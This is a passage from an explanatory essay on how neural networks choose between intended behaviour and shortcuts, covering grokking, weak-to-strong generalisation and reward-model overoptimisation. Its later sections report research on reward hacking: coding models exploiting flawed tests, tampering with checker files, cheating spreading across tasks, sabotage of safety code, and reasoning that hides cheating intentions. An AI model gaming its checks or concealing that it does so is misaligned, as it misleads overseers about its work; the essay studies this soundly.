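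Abbe and colleagues hid the three votes among 40 bits and trained four kinds of network on 32,768 examples. None of the four recovered the majority vote itself. A random features model, in which the first-layer weights are random and fixed and only the output weights are trained, learned the min-degree interpolator, and a transformer came very close to it. An ordinary multi-layer network and a very wide two-layer network learned a mixture of this interpolator and the majority vote.

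For the random features model, Abbe and colleagues proved that this preference holds when the model has very many features and input bits, and a suitable activation function. A random feature contains only a faint trace of any high-degree monomial, so the model needs large output weights to express one. Gradient descent that starts with output weights of zero finds the fit with the smallest weights. The cost of a fit is roughly the sum of its squared coefficients, each multiplied by d^k, where d is the number of input bits and k is the monomial's degree. With 100 input bits, and ignoring constants, the majority vote costs

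¾ × 100 + ¼ × 1,000,000 = 250,075

while the min-degree interpolator costs

1½ × 100 + ½ × 10,000 = 5,150

Two further proofs cover simple linear networks. In both, the only choice is between a constant and a bit that never changes during training, and networks with small initial weights learn the constant.

The evidence for transformers is experimental. With 15 input bits, a transformer trained to compute x1x2, but never on inputs where both bits were −1, learned a function very close to x1 + x2 − 1. Another target was the sum of the products of every three neighbouring bits, with the bits arranged in a circle. The training data left out all inputs where three particular neighbours were −1. The transformer replaced the product of those three bits with lower-degree terms, so the function it learned lacked the target's circular symmetry. Abbe and colleagues then added a penalty for changing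 the output when the bits are reordered. The transformer mostly recovered the missing product, and its generalisation error fell from 8.14 to 0.95. A designer who knows that the intended behaviour has a certain symmetry can therefore sometimes use it to favour that behaviour over the shortcut, without any labels for the missing cases.

Learning low-degree terms first helps networks learn staircase functions. But when a low-degree shortcut never fails in training, it keeps them from learning the higher-degree terms, because no error remains to drive further learning.

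The substitute can also have a very large error outside the training data. Suppose the target is the product of 15 bits, and training includes only strings with at most six bits equal to −1, as in an early stage of Degree-Curriculum. By a theorem in the same paper, the min-degree interpolator's mean squared error over all strings is more than 9 million, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero.

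### When the preference weakens

The strength of the preference depends on the network and the task. Suppose the target is x1x2 and x1 is always 1 in training. The fits that use only these two bits have the form (1 − α)x2 + αx1x2, where α is 0 for the min-degree interpolator and 1 for the intended function. When x1 = −1, such a fit outputs (1 − 2α)x2 while the correct answer is −x2, so the sign is right only if α is more than ½.

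In the multi-layer network, higher learning rates raised α on a similar task, but α stayed below ½ in every run. Transformers can depart further from the preference when there are few or no irrelevant bits. When its only input was four bits, one transformer almost recovered their product, even though one of the bits was fixed in training. Adding a few irrelevant bits brought back the min-degree interpolator. Random features models with ReLU activation also don't reliably prefer a degree-3 monomial to a degree-4 one.

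The exception most relevant to language models is the transformer with causal attention, in which each position can use only the positions before it, as in models that write text from left to right. Without separate position information, such a transformer reached an α of 0.55 or 0.47 in two of the eight arrangements tested, and 0.15 or less in the others. With position information, the highest α was 0.17. Even at 0.55, the output for x1 = −1 is −0.1x2, which has the right sign but only a tenth of the right size. Weakening these networks' preference for low degree therefore did not make them prefer the intended function.

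### Grokking and the cost of memorising

Abbe and colleagues stopped some transformer runs early because training sometimes became unstable after the network had fitted the data. This leaves open whether much longer training would lead a network to learn a more general rule. Research on grokking shows that longer training sometimes does.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. A network trained on only some of the possible pairs first memorises their answers, and may get the other pairs right only much later.

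The explanation depends on weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. With cross-entropy loss, a network that already gets every training case right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay counteracts this growth, so it favours circuits (parts of a network that carry out a particular computation) that produce a lot of confidence from small weights. Varma and colleagues call such circuits efficient.

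In their account, grokking occurs when the network can fit the data with either a memorising circuit or a general one, the general circuit is more efficient, and the memorising circuit is faster to learn. Suppose the memorising circuit needs weights three times as large for the same confidence. In a one-layer version of their simplified model, the total weight norm needed to reach a given confidence is smallest when 90 per cent of that confidence comes from the general circuit. In deeper versions, it is smallest when the network uses the general circuit alone.

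In a simulation that made the general circuit less efficient, the circuit never grew, and performance on unseen cases stayed poor. Long training therefore helps only if the general solution is the more efficient one.

The theory predicts a critical number of training pairs above which the general circuit is more efficient than memorising, because each additional pair makes memorising less efficient but doesn't affect the general circuit's efficiency. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs, then continued training them on a smaller subset. When the subset's size was below a sharp threshold, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero. As the theory also predicts, the threshold did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Of 200 runs with slightly more pairs than the estimated threshold, at least six ended with middling accuracy, apparently because the two circuits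 were about equally efficient.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, later measured how long the change takes by training networks on similar arithmetic in 384 configurations. By the fitted formula, doubling the amount of data cuts the time by about three quarters, and doubling the weight decay cuts it by about a third. A sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1.0 separated runs that grokked from runs that didn't. However, *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a finding that too much weight decay prevents the network from forming the general solution.

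*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) analyses what happens after a network has memorised its training data, in the limit of very weak weight decay. The network then drifts towards solutions with smaller weights while its training loss stays at zero.

But weight decay can't be the whole explanation. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay, in networks whose weights grew throughout training. Varma and colleagues knew of earlier cases, and suspect that gradient descent itself also tends to produce efficient circuits. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) cites a finding that grokking depends mainly on regularisation (such as weight decay) and the details of optimisation, and less on the network's architecture.

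Grokking is the best evidence that a network that already fits its training data perfectly can still move to a more general solution. But memorising is an unusual shortcut because the network has more to memorise with every new example. A human simulator would not have to grow to handle more questions that people can answer reliably, so adding such questions would not give the direct translator the advantage that extra data gives a general circuit over a memorising one.

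### From word order to grammar

Experiments on English grammar are a closer comparison, because both competing rules are general. The task is to turn a statement into a question. "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get this right with a word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or a grammatical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the word-order rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", while the grammatical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" The training data contains no questions like this, where the two rules give different results.

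Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, kept training small transformers on this task long after they had mastered sentences like those in the training data. Average accuracy on the withheld sentence type rose from under 40 per cent to almost 90. On a second task, changing verbs from the past to the present tense, it rose from under 50 per cent to almost 80. Earlier researchers had stopped training too early, which was part of the reason they concluded that transformers could not learn the grammatical rule.

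Small weights don't seem to explain this shift. The weights grew in all the models, and their size did not predict which ones succeeded. Models of medium depth succeeded most often, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely did.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found a more likely explanation in what the network has to predict. They compared five training objectives, and only language modelling, where the network predicts every word of the statement as well as the question, consistently led to the grammatical rule, though average accuracy on English questions was still only about 75 per cent. Moving the first auxiliary is the simpler rule for forming a question, but a network that predicts whole sentences may need to represent their structure anyway, and the grammatical rule can reuse it.

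To test this idea, Ahuja and colleagues wrote competing grammars for a simpler task and scored each one on how short it was and how well it explained the data. Transformers tended to learn the grammatical rule when a grammar with nested phrases scored better, and failed to learn it in a case where a grammar based on word order did. This is a correlation, but it supports the idea that networks end up learning whichever rule gives the more compact account of all their training data.

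In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) changed the data directly. In half of the usual training examples, the network only has to copy a statement, and some of these statements have a clause in the middle, like the one about the walrus that doesn't sing. The correct copy is the same whichever rule the network uses for questions, so the word-order rule never causes an error on these examples. Yet all 50 networks failed to learn the grammatical rule when the researchers left out the statements with a clause in the middle, and the networks strongly favoured the grammatical rule when every copied statement had one. Every network scored 100 per cent on new sentences of the familiar types.

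The word-order rule is not always a step towards the grammatical one. When the copied statements consistently favoured one rule, the networks learned that rule directly. When the statements were a mixture, some networks settled on the grammatical rule and others on the word-order rule, depending on the random seed, and many kept switching between the two. The training loss and the accuracy on familiar sentences were stable throughout, so a developer watching those numbers could not have told which rule a network was using.

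Ahuja and colleagues also looked for the two rules inside a network by switching off some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. After about 6,000 training steps, they could isolate a part that followed the word-order rule, and after about 9,000, a part that followed the grammatical rule. At that point the whole network got only 5 per cent of the withheld type right. Both parts usually remained until the end of training. But when they added to the original 100,000 examples another 10,000 that only the grammatical rule gets right, they could no longer find a part that followed the word-order rule, even after trying 128 settings for the search.

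The copying experiment suggests that developers of a reporter who have no such examples might still be able to favour the direct translator through other tasks that reward the network for representing the predictor's information in human terms. Those tasks would have to make translation easier without making it equally easy to simulate a human.

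## Evaluators that reward the wrong thing

When an evaluator makes predictable mistakes, the intended behaviour and a shortcut that never fails in training no longer score equally. A system that predicts the raters' judgments scores higher than one that answers honestly, so the top premise fails and continued training leads away from the intended behaviour.

### Why small, predictable errors matter

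Christiano described the consequence in *a problem and three ideas*, the 2021 post with his two-output proposal. If developers keep collecting data, sometimes make mistakes and do nothing clever about them, training ends at the instrumental policy "no matter how good our inductive bias is", where inductive bias means the training method's preference among policies that fit the data equally well.

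His point can be put into numbers. Suppose that this preference favours the honest policy by 10,000 bits, and that raters mislabel one yes-or-no question in 1,000. Suppose also that the instrumental policy predicts each of these mistakes perfectly. The honest policy can do no better than treat the wrong labels as noise at a known rate *e*, which costs it, in bits per question,

−*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

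For *e* = 0.001 this is about 0.011 bits, so the honest policy loses its whole advantage after roughly 900,000 questions. With one mistake in 10,000 questions, it takes about 7 million.

If the mistakes are random, the instrumental policy can't predict them either. Both policies then fit the data equally well, and the honest policy keeps its 10,000-bit advantage however much data arrives. In the long run, the instrumental policy overtakes the honest one only if the errors follow a pattern, and their frequency affects only how much data that takes. The calculation describes an ideal learner that weighs fit against description length. SGD could reach the instrumental policy with more or less data than this, or never reach it.

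### Penalising only clear failures

Christiano suggests asking raters to compare two of the model's answers instead of asking them for the right one, and training on the pair only if they are confident that one is better. Training then penalises an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and does harm only when raters are confident and wrong.

Some wrong labels are harmless. In Christiano's example, a person glances into a room, counts the chairs and misses one that is hidden from view, and people who study the video later miss it too. If the model doesn't know about the chair either, the wrong label gives it no reason to prefer predicting what people would say over answering honestly. The label does damage only if the model knows about the chair and would have reported it. He therefore aimed for labels that aren't wrong in any way the model can identify, and hoped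 that raters could ask the model about their own likely errors. He wasn't sure that the problem could be solved.

Letting raters abstain helps, but only partly. A question they skip no longer counts against the honest policy, but it doesn't count in its favour either, so it returns to a tie. Raters also still make confident mistakes, which count against the honest policy. If raters skipped nine of every ten questions they would have got wrong, the honest policy's advantage in the example above would last for about 7 million questions instead of 900,000.

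### Students that learn their supervisor's mistakes

When an evaluator makes mistakes, training can find the intended behaviour first and the evaluator's errors later, as in version D of the toy example. This reverses the order in the pessimistic argument.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found this order in language models. They trained large models on labels from smaller, less accurate ones, as a stand-in for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves. They compared the supervisor's accuracy with the accuracy the large model, or student, would reach if trained on correct labels, and measured how much of that gap the student closed when trained on the supervisor's labels. In a version with images, the supervisor got 56.6 per cent right. The student got 60.7 per cent with the supervisor's labels and 63.7 per cent with correct labels,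 so it closed 4.1 of the 7.1 points, or 58 per cent.

A student that beats its supervisor has learned something closer to the intended task than to its supervisor's labels. But when students much larger than their supervisors learned to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, their true accuracy often rose and then fell well before they had seen all the training data once. They were therefore learning the supervisor's errors as a general pattern rather than memorizing individual labels.

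Stopping training at the best point would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on that task, and 15 points more on a set of language tasks. But the researchers could find that point only by checking the student against correct labels, which a real supervisor of a more capable system wouldn't have. On the language tasks, stopping when the student agreed most with its supervisor left it 10 points below its result at the best stopping point.

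Another remedy was to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. It also cut the benefit of stopping training at the best time from 15 points to about 5.

The intended behaviour remained partly available inside students trained on faulty labels. In one comparison, the researchers used correct labels to train only a simple classifier on top of each model. The classifier reached 72 per cent accuracy on the original model and 78 per cent on a model first trained on the supervisor's labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent. Like last-layer retraining on balanced data, training the classifier requires correct labels for the cases in question.

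### Which errors a student can learn

Burns and colleagues also compared supervisors that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. When the wrong labels were random, the student often kept improving throughout training and ended up far more accurate than its labels. When the wrong labels fell on the longest inputs, an easy pattern to detect, the student learned the errors much faster than it learned those of an ordinary weak model. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) therefore proposes choosing weak supervisors by what the student inherits from them.

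In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every question, so the student only had to copy it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. With the confidence reward, it fell from about 80 per cent on the original tasks to 5 per cent.

That test matters because one of the study's encouraging results may not hold when humans are the supervisors. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, perhaps because one model's errors are hard for another to predict. Language models train on a vast amount of human writing, so they may find human errors much easier to predict. Burns and colleagues say this could make their results too optimistic.

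### Why the errors come later

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) explains the rise and fall with a small model. Each input combines noise with easy clues to the label, hard clues or both. The supervisor can use only the easy clues, so it guesses on the 30 per cent of inputs that have only hard ones and gets about 85 per cent right overall.

The student learns the easy clues from the supervisor's labels, and it also learns the hard clues because the supervisor correctly labels the inputs that contain both. The easy clues thus help the student learn something the supervisor can't do, much as a lower step helps a network learn a higher one. Oh and colleagues proved that with enough data the student reaches a stage where it gives the true answer on every training example, including those the supervisor mislabelled.

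The decline occurs because residual errors drive learning. Once the student is confidently right on the correctly labelled examples, most of the remaining correction comes from the supervisor's mistakes, and the student replaces correct answers with the supervisor's wrong ones. In an experiment with 20,000 examples, the student's accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent and then fell. Oh and colleagues have no proof of the decline.

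With 2,000 examples, the student fitted every label, including the wrong ones, mostly by memorising the noise in individual inputs, but it was still more accurate than its supervisor. With 75 examples, it gained almost nothing. On altered images of handwritten digits, the student's advantage was 2.4 points with 1,000 examples and 0.7 points with 2,500, although results varied a lot between runs.

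*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes the good period as a window that opens when the student has learned the target and closes when it begins to inherit the teacher's errors. Parts of a target can have windows at different times, so a single stopping time may miss some of them, even if each part on its own would allow a large improvement. In that model, the student also can't recover anything the teacher couldn't represent. Pretraining may relax this limit. Moniri and Hassani (2025) showed in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can learn easy features from its teacher and draw on its own pretraining for harder ones that the teacher lacks.

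Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that language models still overfit to weak supervisors in mathematics. Filtering out the wrong labels left questions of lower quality, and students generalised poorly to hard ones. A two-stage method that improved both the labels and the questions recovered up to 100 per cent of the gap for some models.

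### Pushing a reward model too far

The reward model in RLHF learns from a limited number of human comparisons, so it will overrate some answers even if the raters never make mistakes. The system being trained keeps producing new answers until it finds the overrated ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this with a "gold" reward model that stood in for people. The gold model labelled the data used to train a second, proxy reward model. The researchers then optimised a language model against the proxy and tracked both scores. They measured the language model's distance from its starting point by KL divergence, which reflects how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of this distance, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Choosing the best of n answers moves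 a model a distance of a little less than log n. Penalising the distance during training did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance.

More comparisons let training go further, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as picking a good item from a large set whose qualities follow a bell curve with spread σ. The best of m items is about σ√(2 log m) better than average. With M comparisons, a developer learns about at most 2M items, which limits the gain from the data. Moving the model by a distance K limits it to σ√(2K). Up to constants, the achievable gain is therefore

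σ√min(log M, K)

and training should stop at a distance of around log M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the model can usefully move twice as far, but the possible gain rises by only 41 per cent. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons, this formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

All the labels in that work reflect the true reward, sometimes with random noise, so the limit comes from scarce data. If the raters shared a bias, more comparisons would make the reward model learn that bias more precisely.

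Reward models can also make random label errors harmful. A network that learns directly from plentiful labels averages these errors out. A reward model trained on few labels fits some of the noise, so it consistently overrates certain answers, and a policy can learn to exploit this. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found a pattern this would explain: when choosing the highest-scoring of many answers, noisy labels and small datasets both made exploitation worse. In some cases the true score fell or stayed flat and then rose suddenly as the number of answers grew, so a decline isn't always permanent. Random errors are therefore harmless when labels are plentiful relative to how hard the developer optimises against them.

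### Writing stories for an AI judge

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tracked a similar process in creative writing. AI judges compared pairs of stories, and a language model was trained on their preferences. Some of these judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. A larger reference judge, trained on Reddit votes, separately rated that model's progress.

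With a reasoning judge of 4 billion weights, a writer of 8 billion weights reached its best rating at around step 130 and then declined. A writer of 4 billion weights peaked at around step 320, and smaller ones peaked near the end of the 460-step record. More capable writers may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though the experiment doesn't show that this caused the earlier peaks. In one run, the writer's rating fell from 803 to 501, which on the usual Elo scale means the reference judge would prefer the earlier version's stories about 85 per cent of the time.

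A judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to how well it trained a writer. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge on human-written stories more often than the verdict-only judges did, but the verdict-only judges produced the higher-rated writer in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods. One judge produced a better writer when its accuracy was 79.2 per cent than after further training had raised it to 82.3 per cent. A judge's size was a more dependable guide. Replacing a 4-billion-weight verdict-only judge with a 14-billion-weight one raised the writer's best rating from 1488 to 1719, even though the writer had only 4 billion weights.

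The reference judge is also a learned model and has its own weaknesses. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the writer's highest-rated stage began with the same line. When another AI judge compared the writers from two of the settings, those trained by verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 contests, which is too close to show which writers were better.

### From half-right programs to exploits

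Success can be measured more reliably in programming. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to write programs, with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. The tests were incomplete and had three weaknesses that a program could exploit. The researchers measured real success with a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward.

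More training entrenched exploitation of the flawed tests. The pass rate on those tests climbed to 86 per cent, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent. Outright exploits became common only in the last 60 steps, when their share rose to nearly 65 per cent.

Early in training, programs that passed both the flawed and the complete tests dominated. Programs that passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete ones then became more common, before outright exploits took over. This looks like a staircase towards exploitation, since the partly correct programs already earned a high reward.

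The model's understanding also developed in stages. The researchers questioned it at different points in training and found that it first got better at judging whether a program was correct, then at predicting whether it would pass the tests, and then at working out how to exploit the difference. In one example, the model solved a sorting task honestly at step 20. By step 40 it was using an exploit, which it treated as a legitimate solution in its written reasoning. At step 80 it expressed doubt, and at step 140 it wrote that the program did not solve the problem but would pass, and submitted it.

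The order alone doesn't show that the earlier stages were necessary. Beigi and colleagues found that suppressing the internal activity associated with these three abilities reduced exploitation, which suggests the model was using them. A stronger test would be to remove the reward for half-right programs, as Abbe and colleagues removed the lower terms of their staircase, and check whether exploits still appear.

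There is also evidence that gaming spreads from one task to another. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on number puzzles where a model could earn the reward either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files that defined and checked it. They then tested the models on ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 to 38 per cent for one model and from 4 to 41 per cent for another. The models cheated in a different way on the new problems, so they had apparently learned something broader than one trick. Khalifa and colleagues also describe earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code.

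### Exploits that are hard to find

A predictable error does no harm if the network never learns to exploit it. In the staircase theory, an error that depends on many new features at once can take longer to learn than any practical training run lasts. In reinforcement learning, the system also has to try the exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. In a run of 100,000 attempts, an exploit that the model tries once in a million has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing, while one that it tries once in 10,000 should appear about ten times.

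Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the number puzzles, and only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at solving the puzzles, although cheating was possible throughout. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls reward hacking the inevitable consequence of optimising under information bottlenecks. That may be true of unlimited optimisation, but these six training runs ended without the models learning to cheat.

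A small number of cheating examples changed the result. The researchers next trained models on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, which had cheated in 1.2 per cent of them. The models hardly cheated at first, but several learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one ended up cheating on 96 per cent of the puzzles. Some models stopped producing correct solutions that they had produced earlier. Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated, so a few examples are not always enough.

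Complexity therefore protects against an exploit only when the model lacks the features the exploit requires and has never seen it done. Pretraining supplies many such features, and a more capable model has more of them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models with no training on a set of simple grid games scored well on the visible reward but poorly on hidden safety objectives.

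### Improving the evaluator during training

Developers don't have to keep a faulty evaluator. Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on the model that cheated most, and each brought cheating below 20 per cent. The remedies' effects on honest performance varied much more.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Remove cheating from the worked solutions | a reliable check, once, before training | about 78%, the highest |
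| Reduce the reward for detected cheating | a detector during training | recovered and kept improving |
| Forbid cheating in the prompt, mildly | nothing extra | about 40% |
| Forbid cheating in the prompt, strictly | nothing extra | fell to zero |

The size of the penalty matters because a detected cheating attempt still earned part of the reward. If the penalty is 0.75 points out of 1, cheating earns 0.25, and an honest attempt earns more on average once it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. If the penalty is only 0.25, honest attempts have to succeed more than three-quarters of the time. Larger penalties worked better in the experiment.

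Cheating was easy to detect in these puzzles because it always meant altering a file. In other settings, penalties can teach a model to hide its cheating. Khalifa and colleagues cite a study by Baker and colleagues in which a reasoning model first cheated openly, then, under stronger optimisation pressure, kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intentions.

Developers can also restrict how the model changes. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) limits weight updates to directions taken from a clean reference, and this substantially delayed reward hacking. A delay is useful if training ends or the developer finds the fault before the exploit appears.

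Repairs are less reliable once a model has learned to exploit its evaluator. When Beigi and colleagues blocked some of the weaknesses in their tests, the models exploited the remaining ones instead. When they switched to the correct reward, exploitation subsided, but the model could still explain how to exploit the flawed tests when questioned. It quickly resumed doing so when the researchers brought those tests back.
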